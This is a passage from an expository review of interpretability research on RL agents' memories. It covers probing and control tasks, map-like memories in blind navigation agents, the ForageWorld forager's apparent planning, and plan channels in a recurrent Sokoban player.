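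Even a score above the ceiling would not prove that the network tracks the gradient, because the ceiling assumes that the probe receives the state in its original form. Suppose the state is a single number $x$, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the gradient is $x^3$. A linear probe on $x$ explains 84% of the variance. If a network stores only $x$, but in two units as $\tanh(x)$ and $\tanh(2x)$, a weighted sum of the two explains over 95%. The network would appear to track the gradient, although it only encodes the state nonlinearly. The obvious comparison is a network of the same type trained only to estimate the state, with no actions or rewards.

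Changing the goal would be a more direct test. If the same cell had to settle at a different voltage, the belief after a given history of observations and actions would stay the same, but the gradient would change. A network that stored the belief could then adapt by retraining only its output layer, while one that stored only the gradient would have to change its memory. Hennig and colleagues similarly note that a belief state is sufficient for any task in the same environment.

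Another test would add a hidden quantity that affects the observations but never the cost, so that it is part of the full belief but not the gradient. Even untrained networks retain irrelevant information, so decoding this quantity would not show that the network stores the full belief unless training had clearly made it easier to decode.

The reversal task also suggests a problem with the gradient account. Choosing the current action in that task required only one bit, but the next update required the full probability. Similarly, a controller that is unsure of the state should give more weight to each new observation than one that is confident. The gradient at one moment need not contain the controller's confidence, so a memory of the gradient alone may be enough to choose the current action but not to calculate the next gradient.

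### Searching for features without naming them first

A researcher who fits a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for recurring patterns in a network's activity. It converts a hidden state $h$ into a longer list of non-negative numbers $z_j$ and then rebuilds $h$ as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_j$. Training minimises

$$\Big\| h - \sum_j z_j d_j \Big\|^2 + \beta \sum_j z_j.$$

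The second term penalizes using many directions at once, so most of the $z_j$ are zero for any one state. Researchers then examine the moments when a particular $z_j$ is active and look for what they have in common. Koul and colleagues used autoencoders for a different purpose, turning each whole state into a discrete code in order to extract finite-state machines.

In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to an agent that had to infer which of two hidden rules assigned shapes to buckets. The agent was a Transformer that reread up to eight earlier rounds at every decision, so it had no recurrent memory. They compared the autoencoders' features mainly with the shape and bucket the agent chose, which describe its action more directly than its belief about the rule.

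*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to the memory of recurrent language models. In models such as Gated DeltaNet, the memory is a matrix, and each word or word fragment adds a simple matrix to it. Young trained features with the same form as these additions, so a feature could directly replace an addition before the model continued. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions in a small model, substituting the best-matching feature changed the final predictions less than deleting the addition did.

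The method did better than deletion, but that is a modest standard, and it did no better than chance in a larger model. When Young retrained the autoencoder from different random starting weights, fewer than 1% of the individual features closely matched, so a single feature is weak evidence that the model itself uses it. A decision-making agent's belief, such as 0.74, could pose a further problem because it varies continuously and is never absent. An autoencoder that favours rarely active features might split that belief into several ranges that the network does not treat as separate.

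## Navigators that remember where they have been

In the reversal task, the player needed only one probability to summarize the past. The belief state of an agent crossing an unfamiliar building would need a probability for every possible floor plan. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that classical robot software builds an explicit map from past observations, whereas a network trained end to end has to learn something equivalent. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) asked whether a recurrent network that learns only to reach a goal also stores a map. They gave the network no vision so that it could not navigate by landmarks.

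### Finding a goal without sight

The agents moved through virtual copies of real buildings. Each episode set a goal relative to the starting point, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west. At every step, the agent received the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading relative to the start, and its previous action. It could move forward 0.25 metres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within 0.2 metres of the goal. The agent had no camera or touch sensor, so it could find a wall only by walking into it.

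The policy was an LSTM with three layers of 512 units, so its hidden state, including the memory cells, held 3,072 numbers. Wijmans and colleagues rewarded it for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. They trained it in 483 buildings and tested it on 1,008 episodes in 18 others, so any information in its hidden state about a test building's layout had to come from the current episode.

The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. To measure how direct their routes were, the researchers used

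$$\text{SPL} = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\, \frac{d_i}{\max(d_i,\, l_i)},$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $d_i$ is the length of the shortest route and $l_i$ is the distance the agent travelled. An agent that walks 16 metres when 10 would do scores 62.5% for that episode. The blind agents averaged 62.9%. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of buildings, had a similar success rate of 94.0% but an efficiency of 83.0%.

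The blind agents spent most of their time near walls, although the reward favoured short routes. A simple algorithm called Bug also follows walls. It heads straight for the goal and, when it hits an obstacle, follows the edge until it gets past. Even with an oracle that always gave it the better direction to turn, Bug had an efficiency of only 46%. Wijmans and colleagues also trained an agent in a single building with fixed coordinates, where it could store the layout in its weights. That agent took almost perfect shortest paths there and did not follow walls, but it failed every episode in a new building.

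### How far back the memory reaches

The blind agent receives its current position at every step, but it needs memory to locate the walls. It even needs memory to detect a collision, because a single position reading doesn't show whether the last step forward moved it.

To find out how much history the agents used, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt the hidden state at each step from only the latest $k$ observations, starting from zeros. With $k = 1$, the success rate was close to zero. Performance kept improving until $k$ was about 1,000 steps, in which an agent typically travels 89 metres.

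In training, the network's memory is empty only at the starting point, where its position reading is zero, but in this test it may be empty anywhere. Some of the failures may be due to this mismatch. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge the problem and also trained agents with a fixed memory limit. These agents performed better than those whose memory was cut to the same length only at test time, but a limit of 256 steps, the longest that was practical to train, was still worse than no limit. So the agents almost certainly benefit from remembering events hundreds of steps in the past, though the figure of 1,000 is approximate.

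### Giving the memory to a second agent

Wijmans and colleagues then tested whether the stored information could help another agent. After the first agent reached its goal, they copied its final hidden state into a second agent and gave that agent the same starting point and goal. The second agent had the same design but its own weights, learned by making trips with memories of this kind. Its efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent.

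The increase of 22 points overstates the memory's contribution. The researchers also trained second agents with either an empty memory or the memory of an untrained LSTM that they had moved along the same path. Both kinds scored about 72%, 13 points below the agents given the first agent's memory. They did better than the first agent partly because the comparison omits the 5% of trips on which the first agent failed. Without those trips, the first agent's own efficiency rises to about 66%. The 13 points are the fairer measure of what the trained memory adds, and still a large improvement.

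The transferred memory was just as useful for the return trip from the goal to the start, which suggests that it contained more than a list of moves to repeat.

The second agent gained mainly by leaving out detours. Let $D(P, Q)$ be the average walking distance from points on path $P$ to the nearest point on path $Q$. If only the first agent walks into a dead end, $D(\text{first}, \text{second})$ is large, because the points in the dead end are far from the second path, but $D(\text{second}, \text{first})$ stays small. $D(\text{first}, \text{second})$ was larger by 0.52 metres with the trained agent's memory, 0.23 with the untrained LSTM's and 0.21 with an empty one.

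Wijmans and colleagues also argue that the memory includes inferences about places the first agent never visited. On trips where the first agent was less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, or 0.55 metres on the return trip. This evidence is weaker because an agent with an empty memory would also stray from the first agent's path, and the researchers don't report how far. Also, 0.32 metres is little more than one step forward.

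In another test, second agents received no position readings, so they had to rely on the transferred memory and their own previous actions. They often completed trips of up to 5 metres.

### Decoding collisions, free space and past positions

Wijmans and colleagues also used probes to find out what the hidden state contained. A linear probe identified with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. It still reached 96% using only the ten most useful of the hidden state's 3,072 numbers. When they plotted these ten numbers in two dimensions, the states formed four clusters: one for collisions, one for successful forward moves and two for turns.

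For the map, they trained a multi-layer decoder to mark which places near the agent's path were free to walk through. They scored it by intersection over union, the number of cells free in both the predicted and true maps divided by the number free in either. Maps decoded from the trained agent's memory averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for an untrained network's. If the true and predicted maps each had 100 free cells, they would share about 49 of them at 32.5% and about 22 at 12.5%. The maps from the trained agent are therefore clearly better than the baseline but far from exact.

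The map result did not extend to agents with depth cameras. By the same measure, the trained sighted agent scored 40.1% and an untrained one 42.9%. The trained agent scored higher, 61.8% to 53.1%, on a measure that gives free and blocked space equal weight. Without the untrained agent for comparison, the sighted agent might have seemed to store a better map than the blind one. Wijmans and colleagues find no convincing evidence either way. They suggest that maps emerge only when a task has no easier solution, and a camera may provide one.

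A third set of probes estimated where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. They were less successful for positions on detours, which Wijmans and colleagues take as a sign that the agent forgets detours and keeps only what helps it reach the goal. Of the 216 test episodes they labelled by hand, 62% contained at least one detour, and the detours averaged 101 steps.

However, a position on a detour is harder to predict, even for a probe with information about the rest of the route. If an agent walked directly from one known point to another, its position halfway is easy to estimate, but if it walked in a loop, it could have been anywhere on that loop. The second agent's habit of skipping detours doesn't show that its memory lost them, because it could also skip a corridor that its memory had marked as a dead end.

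### What a probe's score can mean

A probe's score depends on the probe as well as the memory. Suppose an agent in a straight corridor stores only its last two positions. When it tries to move forward, the difference between them is 0 if it hits something and otherwise 0.25 or −0.25, depending on its direction. A multi-layer probe can compute this difference, check whether it is zero and report every collision, even if the network never compares the positions. A linear probe can't, because no single threshold separates 0 from values on both sides of it.

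The linear probe's 98% accuracy therefore suggests that the hidden state already contains something close to a collision signal. But a linear probe might also be able to detect collisions from a random nonlinear function of the two positions. An untrained LSTM would be the right comparison, but Wijmans and colleagues compare the probe only with random guessing, which is 50% accurate. They also did not alter the ten collision units to see whether the agent would act as if it had hit a wall.

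A probe can also memorise its training examples. A linear probe on 3,072 numbers has 3,073 adjustable weights, including the constant, so it can usually fit any yes-or-no labels for 3,073 states, even random ones. The collision probe was trained on a million states, far too many for memorisation to explain its accuracy.

Wijmans and colleagues tested all their probes in buildings that had not been used to train either the agent or the probe. This gives further protection because successive hidden states on one walk are very similar. If a researcher split the steps of a walk at random into training and test sets, a probe could give the right answer for a test step by memorizing the steps on either side.

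A control task measures how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the idea for language models. Suppose a probe predicts whether each word in a sentence is a noun, a verb or something else. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, relabels the text with these tags and trains the same kind of probe again. The tags are arbitrary, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which tag goes with which word. The difference is called selectivity:

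$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes with similar accuracy. A very flexible probe's high score is less informative if the probe does nearly as well on random tags.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to random tags, which make an unnatural task best solved by pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. By selectivity, it would rank as the worst of the probes compared, although another test in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that a hidden state can't contain information about random tags. A state that identifies a word also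 determines the tag assigned to it.

Labels for sequential data can be shuffled more carefully. In the language models studied in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the right label for a state depends partly on its position in a chain of reasoning. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, so a probe can't beat the control just by identifying that position. For the blind agents, a researcher could similarly shuffle the true maps among episodes with paths of similar shape.

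Most of the results from Wijmans and colleagues have a control, though none uses random labels. The table lists these controls. All the results come from buildings outside the training set.

| What the hidden state was used for | Method | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collision | Linear probe | 98% correct | 50% by random guessing |
| Drawing free space | Multi-layer decoder | 32.5% overlap | 12.5% from an untrained network |
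| Locating the agent 100 steps earlier | Multi-layer probe | 1.0 m error | 3.2 m using a state from another episode |
| Repeating the trip | Second agent | 85.0% efficiency | About 72% with an empty or untrained memory |

The map decoder also learned what buildings are usually like. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the decoder has to rely on such patterns to fill in places the agent never visited. The untrained network controls for what the decoder can infer about buildings in general, but not for what it can infer from the agent's path, which the trained network may store more accurately. A decoder that received the true path and the list of collisions would show whether the memory holds anything more.

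### Why handing over the memory is stronger evidence

The map decoder learns from correct maps, and its score shows only that a map can be computed from the hidden state. The second agent never receives a map and learns from the same reward as the first agent. Its score shows that the hidden state contains enough information, in a usable form, to improve navigation. Unlike decoding, handing the hidden state to the second agent is also an intervention.

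The second agent is a large network that has learned to read the first agent's memory, so it could be combining a stored path with what it has learned about buildings, as the decoder does. The handover therefore doesn't prove that the memory contains a map in any strict sense. Wijmans and colleagues define a map broadly, as a spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts, and make no claim about how the network stores it.

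It also doesn't show that the first agent used the same information for its own decisions. The experiment with limited memory is some evidence that it did, because altering the first agent's hidden state made its performance worse. But that experiment removed everything older than $k$ steps, not just the layout. A more direct test would return the first agent to its starting point with its final hidden state intact and no further training. If it then took a shortcut, its policy would be using what it had stored.

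### A forager in an open world

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had to keep choosing where to go next, unlike the blind agents, which had one goal per episode. Their simulated world, ForageWorld, is a 96-by-96 grid with lakes, predators and patches of cows, which serve as food. The agent sees only the 9-by-11 area of cells around it. Food runs out where the agent eats and returns slowly, so the agent has to leave patches and come back to them later. Each episode takes place in a new arena and lasts until the agent dies or reaches 100,000 steps.

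The reward at each step depends on whether health, food, water and energy are above 5:

$$r = 0.1\Big(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{4} \text{sign}(x_j - 5)\Big).$$

It is 0.5 if all four are above 5, and 0.3 if one is below. The policy was a GRU with 512 units. In the main experiments, the network also had to estimate its position relative to its starting point during training, and it did not receive this position as an input.

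Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed the agent much as biologists analyse animals. At the start of an episode, it walked in loops out from the starting point and back, each in a new direction. Later it mostly walked directly between patches it had already found. Agents without recurrent memory got stuck in small loops and died sooner.

To find out what influenced the choice of patch, they fitted a statistical model to 7,978 cases from five agents, using information from 50 steps before the agent ate. The agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen many cows. They also tended to avoid patches where they had met predators, but this effect was much smaller.

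These preferences are statistically clear, but they predict individual choices poorly. The model's reported log-likelihood implies that it typically assigned a probability of about 53% to the agent's choice, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The model also has no term for distance. A patch visited recently is likely to be nearby, so some of the apparent preference for recent patches may just be a preference for close ones.

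### Is the forager planning?

The argument for planning relies mainly on decoding. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the agent's position at various times before and after the current step. The predictions were better than the study's chance baseline up to 50–100 steps in both directions, and improved as the agent trained. An expert agent ate about once every 95 steps, so this horizon is roughly the time between meals.

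The agent had no world model, a component that predicts the results of its actions, and nothing in its training rewarded planning. In an article about the study, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call the prediction of future positions "a strong indicator of planning". They acknowledge that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent plans its route to food, decides at each step or follows a simple rule, which is why the evidence from the hidden state is important.

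But a memory that stores only the current position would also let a probe predict future positions. Let $p_t$ be one coordinate of the agent's position, measured from its average, with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the coordinate now and $n$ steps later. If one guesses that the agent will stay where it is, the mean squared error is

$$E\big[(p_{t+n} - p_t)^2\big] = 2(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2.$$

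The best linear guess is $\rho\, p_t$, which moves the estimate towards the average position. Its error is

$$E\big[(p_{t+n} - \rho\, p_t)^2\big] = (1-\rho^2)\,\sigma^2,$$

which is smaller by a factor of $(1+\rho)/2$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the squared error falls by 25%. No plan is involved, only the fact that an agent far from the middle of its range tends to come back. The same calculation works for positions $n$ steps in the past.

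The study's baseline is the average distance the agent moves, so beating it doesn't show that the hidden state contains more than the current position. Sleep also makes prediction easier, because expert agents were asleep on about 26% of steps and don't move while asleep.

There is some evidence that the memory contains more than the current position. The probes for past and future positions relied on partly different units, and the difference grew for more distant times. If the current position were the only useful information, the probes would probably use it in much the same way. But the direction of travel, which an agent can have without a plan, could explain the difference.

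Wijmans and colleagues also tried to decode the blind agents' future positions. Their baseline was a probe that received hidden states from other episodes. The real hidden states gave better predictions than this baseline at 10 steps ahead. Further ahead, they did no better in absolute error and worse in relative error, mainly because the probe failed to anticipate when the agent would turn back. The agent learns about walls only by hitting them, so it can't predict when it will have to turn back.

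The extra training objective also weakens the claim that planning emerged by itself. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the requirement to estimate position, the probes decoded past and future positions no better than chance, so the decodable position information depended on that requirement. The agent moved in much the same way without this information, although it earned less reward in large arenas. It might still have stored positions in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

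Fitting the same probes to the agent's true current position, direction of travel and view would show how much the hidden state adds. An untrained network would provide another baseline. The data could also be split more strictly. The probes were trained on the first 75% of each episode and tested on the rest, so their training data included every test arena, which was not true of the blind agents' probes.

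Even if the hidden state passed these tests, a researcher would still need to show that the predicted future affects what the agent does. One could find moments when two agents have the same position and view but later go to different patches, and check whether a probe can tell them apart before their paths separate. If the prediction guides behaviour, swapping the part of the hidden state that predicts the destination should send each agent to the other's patch. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports that an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban stores plans that influence its behaviour.

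## A Sokoban player that stores its plan in memory

Unlike with the forager, researchers have both decoded the Sokoban players' planned moves from the hidden state and altered the plan stored there. The players often followed the altered plan. Some of the researchers then traced how the network builds the plan and read parts of that process from its weights.

### A game of irreversible moves

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and has to push every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level is lost if that corner isn't a target. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in a space of 8 by 8 squares.

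Such mistakes greatly reduce the total reward. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the game in which each step subtracts 0.1, a box on a target earns 1 and finishing the level earns 10. A player that solves a level in 30 steps, the median for the training levels, therefore earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. A player that quickly places three boxes but traps the fourth ends with at most 3 − 12 = −9 after 120 steps.

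### A memory laid out like the board

Guez and colleagues introduced the network in 2019 and called it the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM. It learns from reward alone and has no world model. Its hidden state is a stack of grids, called channels, each with the same layout as the board. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, so each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board.

The layers are LSTMs that use convolutions in place of the usual matrix products. A convolution computes the new value at a square from the old values at that square and its eight neighbours:

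$$(K * h)(x, y) = \sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1} K(u,v)\, h(x+u,\, y+v).$$

The nine weights $K(u,v)$ form a kernel, and the network uses the same kernel at every square. It runs through its three layers three times before each move, making nine successive updates. A separate connection sends each channel's average and maximum to every square on the board.

Each image shows the full state of the Sokoban puzzle, so the best action depends only on the current image. Memory can still help, because finding that action takes computation and the hidden state can carry unfinished results from one move to the next. Guez and colleagues found that their network solved more levels if it first received the same image several times without acting. They took this as a sign of planning, but learned rules of thumb might also benefit from extra time.

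### Decoding the planned moves

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that a network plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They looked for two variables at each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either variable can also be "never".

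Each linear probe on the hidden state received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square. These probes did far better than probes given the same square of the visible board, where an empty square looks the same whether or not a box will later cross it. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares barely improved the hidden-state probes, so the information about a square is mostly stored at that square.

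Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network for about two billion steps and combined all three layers in the probe. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of predictions that are right with the share of actual moves that the probe finds. On hard levels, the score was 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for player directions. The probe also identified at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

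A network can form a plan of this kind without memory. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a convolutional network that kept no information between moves, and a probe decoded box directions from it with an F1 score of 84.5% on medium-difficulty levels. This network recomputed its plan for every image, whereas the plan decoded from the recurrent network became longer and more accurate over successive updates.

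Bush and colleagues show pictures of decoded plans developing, in which paths extend forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and plans change after a first route turns out to be blocked. These are selected examples, so they gave a reason to look for a search process but did not prove there was one.

### Changing the stored plan

To test whether the player uses these directions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the player normally takes, and a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. The intervention succeeded if the player then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 levels (25 designs, each in eight rotations and reflections) for these vectors and for random vectors of similar size.

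| Route changed | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | from probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's | random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | from probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often worked too, perhaps because disturbing the short route in any way can be enough when there is only one alternative. But the probe's vectors worked much more often, especially in the third layer.

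Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on ordinary difficult levels. For a probe with weights $p$, they changed the hidden state to

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h).$$

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's score for the chosen direction to $\alpha$. The intervention also sets the scores of the other directions to zero. On average, changing a box's direction had the intended effect 49.3% of the time. The figure rises to 82.5% if success means that at least one of the three alternative directions worked without immediately trapping the box. For the player's direction, the two figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

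The low figures for the player's direction may not contradict the first table, because the tests differ. Bush and colleagues changed a whole route, repeated much of the change at every step and offered one clear alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues changed a single square, so the rest of the stored plan still followed the old route. They suggest that this conflict explains some of the failures. When they stopped intervening, the player usually went back to a better plan.

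Together, the two tests show that the stored directions affect what the player does. The tests are not fully independent, since Garriga-Alonso is an author of both studies. They also do not show whether the network compares alternative plans. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each candidate plan and found none. They concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network did not search by generating plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value.

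### Pacing at the start of a level

The trained player sometimes walks in a small cycle and returns to where it started without touching a box, even though training penalizes each step by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues propose that the cycles give the network time to improve its plan before it makes a move it can't undo.

They collected 13,702 cycles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. On hard levels, the box-direction probe had an F1 score of 51.1% when a cycle began, compared with 68.1% at the same step in episodes without a cycle. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them. The faster improvement is weak evidence by itself, because worse plans have more room to improve.

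Most cycles matter because they take time, and the walking itself contributes little. When the researchers showed the player the first image six extra times, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. In another test, when the player was about to start a cycle, they held it still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original route for at least the next 30 steps.

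To test the role of training, they retrained the network with an extra action, standing still, and gave it a smaller penalty than moving. As that penalty fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the retrained networks stood still more and walked in cycles less, while the total number of steps spent on the two stayed about the same. This is hard to explain if the cycles are leftover mistakes. It is slightly odd, though, that the total didn't rise as the penalty for standing still fell.

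Solving a level gives about 20 more reward than failing (11 compared with −9). Waiting six steps reduces the reward by 0.6, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by at least roughly 3 percentage points. Discounting raises this threshold. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that six extra steps raised the success rate from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium levels, but only from 99.3% to 99.7% on levels like those used in training. Waiting at the start of every level would therefore have lowered the reward in training, so training can reward pacing only if the agent does it mainly in levels where it needs more time.

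The network may do this without a separate signal. A probe for whether the player was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always predicting a cycle. Perhaps the player keeps moving around while no planned push is strong enough to determine its next action.

### Channels that mark directions

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the network they had trained in 2024. They could read many of these without a probe. In a channel for pushing right, for example, a strong value at a square means that a box on that square will go right. Some channels use negative values for this, and many are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, so the researchers had to correct for both.

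| Group | What a channel marks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which a box will move in one direction | 20 |
| Player movement | Squares from which the player will move in one direction | 10 |
| Combined paths | Movements in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action | The player's next move | 8 |
| Objects | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the player | 8 |
| No label | Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

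The first three groups are called path channels. Short-term channels mainly store moves for the next ten steps, and long-term channels store later moves. This division is useful when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, then passes it to a short-term channel.

Erasing what the path channels held from the previous step tests whether they carry the plan, because the network must then recompute their values from the current image. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the path channels' larger effect isn't only due to their greater number.

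Editing the box-movement channels made the player take an alternative action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% when using the earlier probe. The margins of error overlap, so this difference is little evidence for Taufeeque and colleagues' view that probes also pick up channels that are only correlated with the plan. The difference was much clearer for player movement, with 53.2% for the channels and 20.7% for the probe.

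The network turns its plan into an action in a few stages. Since the player pushes a box from behind, the player-movement channels copy the box's path, shifted by one square. Another set of channels picks out the direction stored at the player's current square. A final set spreads that direction across the whole board, where the output layers read it. Editing the final set changed the action in 99.7% of cases.

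### How a path grows

The kernels between path channels contain simple facts about pushing. Let $R(x,y)$ and $D(x,y)$ be the values for pushing a box right and down from column $x$ and row $y$, with rows numbered from the top. In an idealised form, the kernels add the following to $R(x,y)$:

$$w\big[R(x-1,y) + R(x+1,y)\big] + v\big[D(x,y-1) + D(x+1,y)\big].$$

The term $R(x-1,y)$ extends a path forwards, because a box pushed right from the previous column arrives at $(x,y)$ and can continue. The term $R(x+1,y)$ extends a path backwards from a square where a push to the right is already planned. The last two terms do the same around a corner. The straight weight $w$ is larger than the turning weight $v$, so paths tend to continue straight until something blocks them.

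The image first activates path channels near boxes and targets. Negative values appear at walls and other obstacles, and the same kernels spread them along a path. When short-term channels for different directions are active at the same square, they weaken each other until only one remains active.

A small example shows how these parts work together. The box is at A and the target is at G. Walls border the grid on the right and below. The drawing leaves out the floor above and to the left, where the player stands to push the box.

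| A (box) | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | wall | wall |
| E | F | G (target) |

The correct plan is down from A, down from D, right from E and right from F. Pushing the box right twice would take it to C, where it would be stuck. The next table shows which values appear after each update in the idealised version.

| Update | From the box | From the target | From the wall below C |
|---|---|---|---|
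| Start | Down at A, right at A | Right at F | Negative at the wall |
| 1 | Down at D, right at B | Right at E | Negative for down at C |
| 2 | Right at E | Down at D | Negative for right at B |
| 3 | Right at F | Down at A | Negative for right at A |

At the start, both "down" and "right" look possible at A. The first update extends each path by one square in a straight line. In the second update, the path from the box turns at E and the path from the target turns at D, so the two overlap. Meanwhile, the negative value has travelled from the wall to C and around the corner to B. After the third update, "down" at A has gained support from the target and "right" has lost strength. The two directions then compete, which removes "right" and leaves the four correct pushes.

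The real network behaves less neatly than the idealised version. In a level with two equally good routes, for example, it settled on one only during its second move. In the idealised version, the correct path also meets a wall, directly below E, and the negative value there should travel back up through D to A. The support from the target can outweigh that value in this example, but it is less clear how the real network distinguishes a bend from a dead end.

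### Testing the parts

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the backtracking in a 20-by-20 level where a path growing from the target ran into a wall. Negative values spread back along the path, which faded, and another branch replaced it. When they made the values at the wall positive, the network kept the bad path and tried to connect it to the box through the wall.

They repeated this on 512 levels, using cases where part of a plan lost more than half its strength next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. So negative values account for most of the pruning of distant moves, while competition between directions probably plays a larger part for near-future moves.

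To test how routes compete, they used a level with two equally good ones and set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active, whereas normally the stronger one suppressed the other.

In a further experiment, the researchers wrote two unfinished paths into the hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer path three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one. The network therefore seems to favour the path that connects to the target first, and to break ties by the strength of the connection. It usually takes short routes because short paths usually connect sooner.

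This bears on the earlier doubt about search, because the network holds competing paths at the same time and removes some of them, even though it has no separate score for each complete plan. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the channel values to estimates of future reward, but note that the channel values don't reflect the penalty for each step.

### Larger boards

The network's output layers accept only boards of the size used in training. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) replaced those layers with a small probe for the next action, which worked on boards of any size. The player then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training boards in both dimensions. It also solved long zig-zag levels up to 15 by 15, but none that were 16 by 16 or larger, no matter how much extra time it had.

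The cause was visible in the path channels, where values on large boards weakened with each square until the path stopped growing, typically after 10 to 15 squares. If each extension keeps 85% of the previous value, for example, only 9% remains after 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 raises the factor from 0.85 to 1.02, so the path no longer fades.

Taufeeque and colleagues made this change to the kernels that update the hidden state. With a factor of 1.2, the player solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 and a 40-by-40 version of the backtracking level. The main text gives the factor for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4, but the appendix shows the network at 1.4 stuck in a loop, unable to remove a wrong path. This failure makes sense because, in the example, a factor of 1.4 would make each extension 19% stronger than the last.

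This is some of the best support for the account, because the researchers used the account to diagnose a failure and fix it without retraining the network. However, they had designed the levels where the fix worked, and the network still failed on even larger ones.

### What the account leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues say they have only partly reverse-engineered the player. They cannot explain how the player decides to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan. They found no clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels.

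The labelled channels are also only partly explained. The researchers tried to predict each channel's values from the objects on the board and the moves that followed. For the box-movement channels, the average correlation was 0.66, or a little under half the variance. They regard this as a lower bound because a channel can also hold a path that the player later rejects, which the actual moves would not show.

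The kernels in the account are averages over many individual kernels. Some of these show the ideal pattern, but most don't match it exactly, often because they are shifted or include an extra square or two. The analysis also largely leaves out the LSTM's memory cells. Replacing the cells' contents with averages at the start of each move lowered performance by 21%, while doing the same to the hidden state $h$ left the network unable to solve any level.

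A stricter test would be to build a player from the described rules alone and compare its plans with the network's. Sussillo and Barak did something similar when they ran linear approximations in place of their network. Taufeeque and colleagues don't report such a test, but they looked for the same structures in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed clear competition between directions. They labelled the channels in these four networks automatically. On the first network, the labelling method reached an F1 score of 73.7% at finding the movement channels they had labelled by hand.

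### Did the board-shaped memory make the work easier?

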